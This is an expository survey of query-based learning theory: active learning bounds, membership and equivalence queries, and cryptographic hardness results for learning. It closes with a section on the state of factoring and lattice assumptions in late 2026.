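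These bad cases are targets with very few positive or very few negative points. If an interval contains 20% of the data, the learner finds a positive point after five random labels on average and then locates the two endpoints by binary search. Dasgupta's *splitting index* ρ measures this difference. The learner must eliminate at least one hypothesis from every remaining pair that disagrees on more than a fraction ε of inputs. An input ρ-splits these pairs if either label would eliminate a hypothesis from at least a fraction ρ of them. Any active learner can need 1/ρ labels, and Dasgupta's general algorithm needs about d/ρ, where d is the VC dimension. For thresholds ρ is ½, but for tiny intervals it is about ε. Inputs that split well may also be rare, and then the learner needs a very large pool to find one.

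Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found a simpler measure for the worst case over all distributions and targets. The *star number* s is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a central concept h₀ and, for each of the inputs, another concept that differs from h₀ on that input and on none of the others. Singletons on n-bit strings have star number 2ⁿ − 1, the same number as in Angluin's lower bound. For an infinite class and correct labels, Hanneke and Yang proved that, up to constant factors, the number of labels is

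at least max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε) } and at most min(s, d/ε) · log(1/ε).

The number of queries needed therefore grows logarithmically in 1/ε when the star number is finite, and at least as fast as 1/ε when it is infinite. Intervals have VC dimension 2 but an infinite star number. If they must be at least 0.1 wide and inputs lie between 0 and 1, the star number falls to between 20 and 22, and the number of queries again grows only logarithmically.

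In these worst cases the target can depend on ε, becoming smaller as the learner aims for higher accuracy. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) studies how the error falls when the distribution and target stay fixed while the number of labels grows. For intervals it falls exponentially, because once the learner finds a positive point, it only has to locate two thresholds. For halfspaces, the error after k labels falls faster than 1/k, but sometimes only barely.

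When no concept fits the labels perfectly, choosing which labels to request helps for every concept class, as Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025). The leading term in the number of labels needed is the term for passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to the error of the best concept.

### Leaving the pool

Some of these lower bounds disappear if the learner can query points outside the pool. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that these membership queries reduce the number of labels needed to learn halfspaces in the plane from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), but do not help with intervals. When the data lie on a circle, a line that cuts off a tiny arc still has half the plane on its far side, so the learner can quickly find both labels by querying points far from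 the data. A tiny interval is not part of a larger region that the learner could find this way.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Labels from a pool, worst case | Membership queries, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | about log(1/ε) | about log(1/ε) |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite | about 1/ε | about 1/ε |
| Halfspaces in the plane | 3 | infinite | about 1/ε | about log(1/ε) |

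Wang and Dughmi leave open which property of a class plays the role of the star number for membership queries.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) point out in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that even a tiny amount of noise can make labels queried far from the data useless. They study inputs with d real coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution, where the halfspace gives one of the labels to only a small fraction p of inputs. Finding one of these rare inputs in a pool takes about 1/p labels. The learner needs roughly d of them, and finding one hardly helps it find the next, because random points in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. In bad cases the learner therefore needs about d/ε labels, no better than passive learning, unless the pool is exponentially large in d.

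Diakonikolas and colleagues give a learner that needs only about 1/ε membership queries, plus d times a power of log(1/ε). It searches for rare inputs only a few times instead of d times. It also runs in polynomial time and tolerates noise, with error at most a constant times the best halfspace's error, plus ε.

### Circuits and the NP oracle

Boolean circuits are much more expressive than automata, yet a learner needs far less information from equivalence queries to identify a circuit. Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, describes a 1996 result by Bshouty, Cleve, Gavaldà, Kannan and Tamon. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm can identify any circuit of polynomial size with polynomially many equivalence queries if it has an NP oracle. This oracle solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether some circuit with 1,000 gates fits all the counterexamples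 so far. The oracle has no access to the target circuit, so it adds computing power but no information about the target.

The algorithm is based on majority vote. Suppose the target has 100 inputs and 1,000 gates. Each gate takes about 24 bits to describe (its type and its two inputs), so there are at most about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and an exact vote would need at most 24,000 queries. But a hypothesis containing every candidate would be impossibly large, so the algorithm instead uses the NP oracle to draw random candidates that fit the counterexamples and proposes a majority vote among those.

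A vote among 700 random candidates is enough in this example. Across all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs at once, the vote almost certainly gives the same label as the remaining candidates wherever more than three quarters of them agree. At any counterexample, at least a quarter of the remaining candidates must therefore make the same mistake as the hypothesis, and the counterexample eliminates all of them. About 58,000 equivalence queries then identify the target.

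The small vote is an acceptable hypothesis because 700 circuits and a vote counter make another circuit of manageable size. Combining automata can increase the size far more, because an automaton that runs 700 others at once may need a separate state for every combination of their states.

Tamon reports a similar theorem for membership queries. If a learner with unlimited computing power can identify a class with polynomially many membership queries, then an efficient randomised learner with an NP oracle can do so too. The theorem does not cover circuits, because small circuits can compute singletons, which take exponentially many membership queries to identify.

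Equivalence queries therefore provide enough information to learn circuits, and the obstacle is computation. If P = NP, an efficient learner could compute the oracle's answers itself. Gavaldà concludes that any proof that circuits are unlearnable in this way must assume or prove that P ≠ NP, while Angluin's result for automata holds whether or not P = NP.

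## Why does cryptography defeat learners that ask for labels?

Cryptographers assume more than P ≠ NP, because a code that is hard to break only in the worst case protects few messages. They build functions that stay unpredictable even when an attacker can test them on inputs of its choice. A learner with membership queries has the same access as this attacker. Rivest, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, calls cryptanalysis and machine learning "sister fields". The secret key corresponds to the target concept, and the set of possible keys to the concept class.

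### Functions that look random

A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions f_k, one for each n-bit key k. Each takes an n-bit input and returns one bit, and anyone who knows k can compute it in polynomial time. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell f_k from a truly random function R, which labels every input by an independent coin flip. To state this exactly, let T be a test that makes membership queries and then outputs 0 or 1, and write T(f) for its output when the queries go to f. For every polynomial-time test T and every polynomial p, the difference

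| Pr_k [ T(f_k) = 1 ] − Pr_R [ T(R) = 1 ] |

must be smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The key k is uniformly random.

Parities fail this requirement, although each has an n-bit key (the set S) and is easy to compute. Take two random inputs x and y, and let z be the string that has a 1 exactly where x and y differ. For a parity, the label of z is always the sum of the labels of x and y modulo 2. A random function satisfies this equation half the time, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such checks.

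In the 1980s Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Their construction uses a generator that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. The key is the string at the root of a binary tree, and the generator turns the string at each node into two strings, one for each child. The input bits give the path down the tree, so 011 means left, right, right. The label is the first bit of the string at the end of the path. The tree has 2ⁿ leaves, but reaching one takes only n steps. Fischlin (2001) notes in *Cryptographic Limitations on Parallelizing Membership and Equivalence Queries with Applications to Random-Self-Reductions* that the converse also holds, so pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

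### Valiant's argument

Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function, because the learner would itself provide a test for randomness. Suppose a learner L asks for at most m labels of f_k, then receives a fresh uniformly random input x* and predicts its label correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n), for some polynomial q. Goldberg and colleagues write out the resulting test T, which has query access to an unknown function g:

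1. T runs L and answers its membership queries by querying g. When L wants a random example, T draws a random input and queries its label.
2. T draws x*, gets L's prediction, and queries g for the true label.
3. T outputs 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

If g is f_k, then T outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q(n). If g is a random function and L never saw the label of x*, that label is a coin flip independent of everything L knows, so the prediction is right exactly half the time. The chance that x* is among the inputs L saw is at most m/2ⁿ. In the random case T therefore outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2 + m/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the difference between the two cases is at least

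1/q(n) − m/2ⁿ⁺¹.

With n = 128 and a trillion labels, the second term is about 10⁻²⁷. An efficient learner that stayed 51% accurate as n grew would give T an advantage of about 0.01, which the definition rules out.

An accurate PAC learner would let the test distinguish f_k from a random function much more reliably. Let ε and δ both be 1%, and let T check the hypothesis on 100 fresh inputs, outputting 1 if the hypothesis gets at least 75 right. T then outputs 1 at least about 99% of the time with f_k, but less than once in a million runs with a random function.

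The argument uses only the learner's predictions, so it also covers improper learners, and it holds even under the uniform distribution. Equivalence queries don't help, since a PAC learner can replace them with random examples. Every pseudorandom function f_k has a polynomial-size circuit, so if one-way functions exist, polynomial-size circuits are unlearnable in all these settings. An NP oracle makes circuits learnable, but pseudorandom functions give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can replace the oracle.

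### Why adaptive queries do not rescue the learner

A learner can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. The test T can too, so the definition already covers every adaptive strategy. Rivest notes that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali drew an analogy with learning physics from experiments and concluded that some such problems can be very hard.

The query learners for automata, parities and decision trees all fail on a random function. Flipping one input bit changes the label half the time, whichever bit it is. L* keeps finding new states, because an automaton for a random function needs exponentially many. The search for large Fourier coefficients finds none, since the coefficients are typically around 2⁻⁶⁴ for 128-bit inputs. These algorithms must fail in the same way on f_k, because if one behaved noticeably differently there, it would be a test that separates f_k from a random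 function.

Adaptivity does help when the answers to earlier queries lead the learner to the target. For any polynomial number of rounds d, Fischlin used pseudorandom functions to construct a class that a learner can identify exactly in d + 1 rounds of membership queries. With only d rounds, no efficient learner can predict the labels even slightly better than chance, although it may make polynomially many queries in each round. Each target reveals its key at the end of a chain of queries, and the learner needs the answers from one round to form the queries for the next. To skip a round, it would have to guess a value of a pseudorandom function that it has not queried.

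### When the target is a decryption function

Valiant's argument covers general circuits but not simpler classes such as Boolean formulas. Kearns and Valiant proved that these classes are hard to learn from random examples, using decryption as the function to be learned. Extending their result to membership queries requires encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can ask for decryptions.

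Many cryptographic systems can be broken by an attacker who is allowed to make requests. Rivest gives the example of a signature scheme by Michael Rabin. The signature on a number y is a square root of y modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Forging a signature from the public information alone is as hard as factoring N. But suppose N = 77. An attacker squares 10, which gives 23 modulo 77, and asks for a signature on 23. The possible signatures are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the signer returns 32, the attacker computes the greatest common divisor of 32 − 10 = 22 and 77, which is 11, one of the secret primes. The same calculation with 45 gives the other prime, 7, but 10 and 67 give neither, so a single request succeeds half the time.

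Membership queries would also break a family of cryptosystems that Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed in 2010. Servedio reports that the decryption functions in these systems depend on only O(log n) input bits. Such functions are juntas, which are easy to learn with queries.

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) uses encryption designed to withstand these requests. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the attacker knows the public key and can request the decryption of any strings. It then receives a challenge, the encryption of a random bit b, and must guess b without further requests. The system is secure if, for any polynomial p and large enough n, no efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/p(n). Encryption has to be random, with many possible ciphertexts for each bit, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt 0 and 1 and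 see which result matched the challenge.

Now let the target concept be the set of strings that decrypt to 1. Everything a learner needs is then available to the attacker:

| In the learning problem | In the attack |
|---|---|
| Membership query for x | Request for the decryption of x |
| Random labelled example | A random bit the attacker encrypts with the public key, labelled with that bit |
| Fresh input to predict | The challenge |
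| Correct prediction | Correct guess of the encrypted bit |

The attacker runs the learner with a permitted error of 1/4 and submits its prediction as the guess. This guess is correct with probability at least 3/4, but no efficient attacker on a secure system can do noticeably better than 1/2. A class that can express the decryption functions of a secure system therefore has no efficient learner, even one that uses membership queries.

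Moni Naor and Moti Yung had recently built the first encryption system secure against this attack. Roughly, the sender encrypts the bit under two different keys and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same bit, without revealing the bit. The receiver rejects any ciphertext whose proof is invalid. An attacker can then get decryptions only of ciphertexts it produced itself, whose contents it already knows.

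Combining such systems with Kearns and Valiant's method of moving part of the computation into the input, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that no polynomial-time learner with membership queries can predict:

- Boolean formulas, even if each variable occurs at most three times
- threshold circuits of some constant depth, whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough
- unions or intersections of finite automata
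- two-way automata, which can move back and forth over the input, and nondeterministic automata, which accept if any of several possible paths does
- context-free grammars, which describe nested patterns such as balanced brackets

The theorem holds if at least one of three problems is intractable: deciding whether a number is a square modulo N when the factors of N are secret, inverting RSA, or factoring Blum integers. A Blum integer is a product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 77 = 7 × 11.

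The learner in this theorem finishes its queries before it sees the input to predict. Angluin and Kharitonov also cover learners that keep querying after they see that input and may query anything except it. Plain RSA would not stop these learners. With N = 55 and encryption x³ mod N, suppose the learner has to decrypt 9. It multiplies 9 by 2³, gets 17 modulo 55, and asks for the decryption of 17. The answer is 8, which is twice the secret message, so the message is 4. The stronger theorem uses an encryption system by Dolev, Dwork and Naor that prevents such manipulation.

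### Queries outside the translated inputs

The proof for automata and grammars starts from the hardness of simpler computations and uses reductions. Suppose a learner L′ works for a class C′. To learn a target c from another class C, a new learner L translates the problem into one for L′, using three maps:

- g turns the unknown target c into a target c′ in C′. L never has to compute g, but c′ must not be much larger than c.
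- f turns each input x into an input x′ for which c′(x′) = c(x). L uses it to translate random examples and the input to predict.
- h handles a membership query y from L′. It either supplies an input x for L to query instead, or gives the answer 0 or 1 directly.

Earlier reductions, for learners that make no queries, needed only g and f. Random examples are always outputs of f, but L′ can query any string, including strings that f never produces. The answer to such a query must not depend on the secret target, because otherwise L could not find the answer.

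Angluin and Kharitonov reduce general formulas to formulas in which each variable occurs at most three times. Suppose each variable of a formula occurs at most six times. The map f repeats every input bit six times, so 10 becomes 111111000000. The map g gives each occurrence of a variable its own copy, then adds a check that all six copies agree. The check is a ring of implications in which each copy implies the next and the sixth implies the first. Each copy occurs at most once in the original part and twice in the ring.

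If L′ queries 111111000000, which is 10 with each bit repeated six times, L asks for the label of 10. If L′ queries 111101000000, the copies of the first bit disagree, so the check fails for every possible target and L answers 0 without asking for a label.

This requirement also explains why intersections of automata are hard although a single automaton is easy. An automaton reads its input only once, so the reduction repeats the input many times to allow rereading. For a 20-bit input, a single automaton needs at least 2²⁰ states, more than a million, to check that the second copy matches the first. Twenty small automata can instead each compare one position across all the copies, and their intersection rejects every string whose copies don't match. A small single automaton has to accept some of these malformed strings, and which ones may depend on the secret target. L* can query those strings,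 but L would have no way to determine the answers.

The three-occurrence formulas can also be written as an AND of three formulas in which each variable occurs only once. A learner with membership queries can learn one such formula. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether it can learn an AND of two, but either answer means that some learnable class becomes unlearnable when its concepts are ANDed in pairs. If ANDs of two are unlearnable, the class of single formulas is an example. If they are learnable, the class of ANDs of two is an example, because ANDing pairs of them produces every AND of three.

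### Making queries worthless with signatures

DNF formulas seem too simple to compute decryption functions, so Angluin and Kharitonov based their DNF result on digital signatures instead. They showed that if there is a one-way function that polynomial-size circuits cannot invert, then DNF is either learnable without membership queries or not learnable even with them.

The proof is easier to follow for CNF formulas, which are ANDs of ORs. Negating a CNF gives a DNF, so the two classes are equally hard to learn. The proof turns any CNF φ into a longer one, φ′, whose input has three parts, x, y and z. φ′ is true exactly when φ(x) is true, y is a valid signature on x, and z is a step-by-step record of the computation that verifies the signature. A CNF can check this record because each step depends on only a few bits of the previous step.

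Suppose L′ can learn these signed formulas with membership queries. A learner L can then use it to learn φ without any:

1. L generates its own pair of signing keys and gives L′ only the public one.
2. For each random example x, L adds a signature and a record, and passes the result to L′ with the label of x.
3. When L′ makes a query, L checks whether it contains a valid signature and record for an x that L has already signed. If so, it returns the stored label. Otherwise it answers 0.

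These answers can be wrong only if L′ has produced a valid signature on an input that L never signed, which is a forgery. When all answers are correct, L′ errs with probability at most 1/8. If L erred with probability above 1/4, then L′ would forge a signature at least 1/8 of the time, and the signature scheme would be insecure. In this problem L′ can predict the answers to its own queries, so it learns nothing from them.

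The proof gives L a slightly weaker guarantee than full PAC learning, because it covers only targets of polynomial size and distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can generate.

Jackson's algorithm, which learns DNF with membership queries under the uniform distribution, doesn't contradict the theorem. A uniformly random string almost never contains a valid signature, so φ′ is almost always 0 and easy to predict. The hard distribution is over signed inputs, which L′ cannot generate. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNF when the learner can generate samples from the distribution on its own.

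Later work suggests that DNF is unlearnable in the distribution-free setting. The fastest algorithm that Servedio reports for random examples takes time about 2^(n^(1/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if it is hard to recognise that certain large random logical formulas have no solution. If this assumption and the one about one-way functions both hold, DNF is unlearnable even with membership queries.

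### Kharitonov's extension to fixed distributions

The hard inputs in Angluin and Kharitonov's proof are ciphertexts, whose distribution depends on the key. A learner designed for one known distribution, such as the uniform one, could still succeed. In 1993 Michael Kharitonov ruled this out for Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits, under similar assumptions about factoring and even with membership queries allowed. His proof uses pseudorandom generators instead of encryption. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later showed that five-layer circuits of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring Blum integers is hard. Such circuits resemble small neural networks, and related constructions make some ReLU networks hard to learn from queries.

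Kharitonov also studied constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had shown how to learn these under the uniform distribution by estimating the Fourier coefficients of small sets from random examples. For circuits of depth d with n inputs, their algorithm reaches error ε in time n^(O((log(n/ε))^d)), which is somewhat more than polynomial. Kharitonov proved that membership queries cannot make learning much faster if factoring random m-bit Blum integers takes time at least 2^(m^c) for some constant c > 0.

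The idea is to hide a small pseudorandom function in a large input. The function uses only m = (log n)^a of the n input bits, where a is a constant, so a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute it. An attack on it still takes time around 2^(m^c) for some constant c, which is 2^((log n)^(ac)). If ac = 2, this equals n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial and is 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024.

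Learning algorithms also limit how simple a pseudorandom function can be. For example, polynomial-size DNF formulas cannot compute one, because Jackson's algorithm would predict its labels.

### Which targets are hard

A PAC learner must succeed on every target in the class, so a single hard target is enough to rule one out. Pseudorandom functions provide many hard targets, because no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on average over random keys. Goldberg and colleagues therefore conclude that secure cryptography rules out even much weaker circuit learners, which only have to beat chance on targets drawn from any distribution an efficient program can sample.

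Those targets are random cryptographic keys, however, and few practical tasks require recovering one. The same class of circuits contains conjunctions and parities, which are easy to learn. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction with the success of machine learning in practice, because the algorithms in use aren't guaranteed to learn every circuit and nobody knows how to break standard cryptography with them. The theorems rule out guarantees for whole classes of functions. They don't predict whether a learner will fail on photographs or speech, although researchers have constructed robust classification tasks that contain pseudorandom functions.

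### The assumptions in late 2026

All the hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, and those about factoring look less secure than they did a year ago. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and do not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who was briefed on the discovery, advises assuming that it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

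A polynomial-time algorithm for factoring would matter to learning theory because it would make all three of Angluin and Kharitonov's assumptions false. Anyone who can factor N can also invert RSA and recognise squares modulo N. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported in November that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard from several sources that one of the two companies may have found such an algorithm for ordinary computers. The companies' joint statement does not say so.

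The published advances are smaller. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a researcher factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in September. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes two cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but keys of at least 2,048 bits remain secure. These results matter to people who use old keys, but the learning theorems assume only that factoring time grows faster than any polynomial.

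Diffie–Hellman assumptions concern a different problem from factoring. They assume that someone who sees g^a and g^b, but not the exponents a and b, can't compute g^(ab). The powers are taken modulo a prime or in a similar structure on an elliptic curve. Naor and Reingold have a pseudorandom function based on a version of this assumption, which would still give a hardness result if only the factoring assumption failed. But Prince's warning includes elliptic curves, where many systems now use Diffie–Hellman.

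A large quantum computer would break both kinds of assumption, because Shor's algorithm factors numbers and recovers secret exponents in polynomial time. The theorems based on them therefore apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers. The quantum computer would have to be far larger than any now operating, but estimates of the required size have fallen. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 22,593 error-resistant cat qubits running for 3.14 days. For 256-bit elliptic curves, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates about half a million qubits of a more conventional design.

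Lattice assumptions have held up better. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find a very short vector between two of its points. The main new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers are based on such problems. In late November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the attack weakens them only slightly and poses no practical risk. Anthropic and OpenAI add that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work and do not affect the standards.

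Lattice problems can also replace factoring as the basis for many hardness results in learning theory. Servedio describes how Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattice-based encryption to prove that intersections of n^c halfspaces are hard to learn from random examples, for any constant c > 0. Lattice problems also yield pseudorandom functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. Even if factoring turned out to be easy, these functions would still make threshold circuits and Boolean formulas hard to learn with queries, and Angluin and Kharitonov's reductions would extend the hardness to context-free grammars and intersections of automata.

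Valiant's argument for general circuits makes an even weaker assumption, since it works with any one-way function. That function can come from outside number theory, so an efficient factoring algorithm would not by itself make circuits learnable. The DNF result requires a one-way function that polynomial-size circuits cannot invert, but this can also come from outside number theory.

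## Do label queries still help with noisy labels, unknown distributions or a ban on artificial inputs?

Cryptographic hardness results do not rule out efficient query learners for automata, juntas and decision trees, but the algorithms lose much of their advantage when their assumptions fail. L* needs the target to be an automaton, the Fourier-based learners need uniformly distributed inputs, and most query learners need labels for strings that may look nothing like real data.

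### When no concept fits the labels

An agnostic learner must come within ε of the best concept's error, however the labels are generated. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured in 1994 that membership queries do not help with this. *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009) proved the conjecture for distribution-free learning. Any class that can be learned agnostically and efficiently with membership queries can also be learned that way from random examples alone.

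The new learner does without the oracle by making up the answers. Let L be the agnostic learner that needs queries. Feldman's learner works as follows:

1. Draw a large random sample of labelled examples.
2. If an input appears with both labels, remove the contradictory examples in pairs, one with label 1 and one with label 0.
3. Run L on random draws from the examples that remain. If L queries an input among them, return its label, and answer every other query with 1.
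4. Output L's hypothesis.

Every hypothesis gets exactly one example in each contradictory pair wrong, so removing the pairs doesn't change which concept fits best. The invented answers don't change it either, because they concern only inputs outside the remaining sample. This leaves an ordinary agnostic problem, so L's guarantee applies and its error on these examples is close to the best concept's. With about d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, errors on the sample are close to errors under the true distribution. Here d is the VC dimension of the concepts and L's possible hypotheses taken together.

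Suppose the sample has 1,000 examples, including 50 contradictory pairs. Every hypothesis makes 50 errors on the pairs. If L's hypothesis makes 190 errors on the other 900 examples and the best concept makes 180, the totals are 240 and 230, so the error rate of L's hypothesis is within one percentage point of the best concept's.

This method fails for L*. L* is guaranteed to work only when a small automaton fits the labels, and the invented labels may not fit one. The method also fails for learners that need uniformly distributed inputs, such as the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. With 1,000 sample points among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, the invented target equals 1 almost everywhere, so the algorithm would find only a constant function.

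Feldman's theorem concerns computing time and ignores polynomial factors, so it doesn't contradict Hanneke's result that choosing which labels to request always reduces the number needed for agnostic learning. Feldman's proof also covers learners that only have to achieve, say, twice the best concept's error plus ε, so relaxing the goal in this way doesn't make queries useful.

### A gap under the uniform distribution

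If the inputs are uniform, queries can help even when no concept fits all the labels. With queries, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the best-fitting parity. Finding it from random examples alone is as hard as learning parities with random noise. Feldman proved that there is a gap between learning with queries and learning from random examples if one-way functions exist, which may be a weaker assumption than the hardness of learning noisy parities.

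With correct labels, such a gap between queries and random examples is easy to construct. One can write the key of a pseudorandom function into the labels of a few known inputs. A learner with queries can read the key by querying those inputs, while random examples almost never include them. In the agnostic setting, an adversary can replace these few labels with random bits. The concept still agrees with the labels on nearly every input, but the key is lost. Feldman therefore had to spread the key over almost all inputs, encoded so that a learner can recover it with queries despite heavy noise, but not from random examples.

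The construction splits each input into two parts, z and x, and gives it the label

π_d(z) ⊕ χ_a(x).

Here π_d is a pseudorandom function with key d, χ_a is a parity whose set of positions encodes a secret a, and ⊕ is addition modulo 2. Random examples almost never share the same z, so π_d(z) looks like a new random bit in each example and hides the parity. A query learner can keep z fixed and vary x. The labels then follow the parity or its negation, and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can recover a even if nearly half the labels are wrong.

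The learner also needs d to predict labels for other values of z, but a function that masks its own key might no longer look random. Feldman avoids this by dividing the inputs into p equal parts, each with its own key. The labels in part k encode the keys for parts 1 to k − 1.

Suppose there are ten parts and noise has made the labels in parts 9 and 10 random. Queries in part 8 reveal the keys for parts 1 to 7. No concept beats guessing in parts 9 and 10, so the learner can do much worse than the best concept only in part 8. Guessing there adds at most five percentage points to its overall error. More parts would make this loss smaller, but each class has a fixed number of parts, p, so the learner succeeds only for ε of at least 1/p. With or without label noise, no efficient learner can predict these concepts even slightly better than chance from random examples alone.

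### Learners that must check their assumption

A learner designed for uniform inputs comes with no guarantees if the inputs have another distribution, and checking directly whether they are uniform is impractical. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) note in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that the check takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples for n-bit strings, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

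*Testable learning*, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced, asks for less. The learner may reject the data instead of producing a hypothesis, but with high probability it must meet two conditions:

- If it outputs a hypothesis, the error is within ε of the best concept's, whatever the distribution.
- If the inputs do have the assumed distribution, it does not reject.

With correct labels this is easy, because the learner can measure its error on fresh examples and reject if it is above ε. In the agnostic setting, an error of 30% could be the best possible or far from it, and the learner can't tell which from fresh examples alone.

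Lange and Qiao proved that membership queries give testable learners little extra speed. Their proof uses *refutation*, the task of deciding whether the labels in a sample follow some concept in the class or were chosen by coin flips. A refutation algorithm must be right with probability at least 2/3 in each case.

In the simplest version of the proof, the inputs are uniform, every concept gives each label to half of them, and in the structured case some concept g fits perfectly. Let T be a testable learner that uses membership queries. The following algorithm uses T for refutation, without any oracle for g:

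1. Choose a random function f by flipping a coin for each input when its label is first needed.
2. Keep only the examples (x, y) for which y = f(x), which is about half of them.
3. Set some of these aside as a test set and run T on the rest, answering its queries with f.
4. Report "structure" if T rejects or if its hypothesis is wrong on at most 10% of the test set. Otherwise report "noise".

| | Labels follow a concept g | Labels are coin flips |
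|---|---|---|
| Inputs kept | uniform over the inputs where f and g agree | uniform over all inputs |
| Fit of the best concept | g fits perfectly | no concept fits much better than guessing |
| What T may do | reject, or output an accurate hypothesis | output a hypothesis, but not reject |
| Error on the test set | at most about ε | about one half |
| Report | structure | noise |

When the labels are coin flips, whether an example passes the filter doesn't depend on its input. The remaining inputs are still uniform, so T is not allowed to reject. Its hypothesis can't predict the test labels, because f's values on the test inputs are independent of all the data T received. When the labels follow g, the filter can distort the input distribution, which may cause T to reject. If it does, the rejection shows that the labels follow g.

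T's queries contribute no information about g, because the algorithm answers them with its own coin flips. If T can still distinguish structure from noise, then an efficient algorithm can do so from the random examples alone.

Lange and Qiao extend this argument to unbalanced concepts and imperfect fits, then use a theorem by Kothari and Livni that turns refutation algorithms into agnostic learners. They show that if a class is agnostically testably learnable with queries in time t under a distribution D, it is agnostically learnable from random examples under D in time polynomial in t. D must be spread out enough, like the uniform distribution, that a sample rarely contains the same input twice.

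Sparse parities depend on only k of the n bits. If learning them from noisy random examples takes time n^(Ω(k)), as researchers believe, then so does agnostic testable learning of any class that contains them, such as k-juntas, even with queries. When k is about log n, a query learner that can assume uniform inputs learns k-juntas in polynomial time, but one that must check this assumption would need time n^(Ω(log n)).

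For juntas the lower bound still holds if the learner only has to achieve a constant multiple of the best error, plus ε. The proof uses refutation to find relevant bits. For example, Servedio's junta on 1,000 bits depends on bits 1, 375 and 888. Suppose we replace the first ℓ bits of every example with random ones but keep the labels. A refutation algorithm usually reports structure when ℓ = 0. It usually reports noise when ℓ is 888 or more, because the labels then have no connection to the inputs. Randomising an irrelevant bit doesn't affect how often the algorithm reports structure, so that frequency can change only at ℓ = 1, 375 or 888. A clear drop therefore identifies a relevant bit without membership queries.

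Lange and Qiao show, without any assumption about noisy parities, that no polynomial-time algorithm can testably learn polynomial-size decision trees under the uniform distribution if it uses membership queries only to estimate averages. Kushilevitz and Mansour's search for Fourier coefficients uses queries in this way.

The general theorem compares testable learning with queries to *ordinary* agnostic learning from examples. Ordinary agnostic learning can be easier than testable learning when both use only examples. For monotone functions, whose label never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1, ordinary agnostic learning takes time about 2^(√n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, while testable learning without queries needs 2^(Ω(n)) random examples. The theorem leaves open whether queries can close such gaps, but Lange and Qiao conjecture that they cannot.

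### Using queries to get a proper hypothesis

Bun and colleagues found a different use for queries in testable learning. Earlier testable learners fitted polynomials to the data, so they were improper: a learner for halfspaces, for example, did not output a halfspace. In July 2026 Bun and colleagues gave proper testable learners that use membership queries. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, theirs runs in time

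n^(O(1/ε²)) + 2^(poly(1/ε)),

and for decision trees with s leaves and uniform inputs, in time

(n/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))).

The learner first generates its own inputs from the assumed distribution, queries their labels, and runs an existing proper learner on them. It then has to check that the resulting hypothesis also works on the real data. The two distributions need only be similar enough that every concept's error is nearly the same on both.

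Bun and colleagues use an improper testable learner to help with this check. They mix equal numbers of real and generated inputs, label the real ones 1 and the generated ones 0, and look for a concept that separates them. Suppose some concept outputs 1 on 60% of the real inputs and 50% of the generated ones. Its error on the mixture is 45%, and an error noticeably below 50% shows that the distributions differ in a way the class can detect. If the testable learner rejects the mixture, the distributions must also differ. The full method uses queries to the target to extend this test from the concepts' outputs to their errors.

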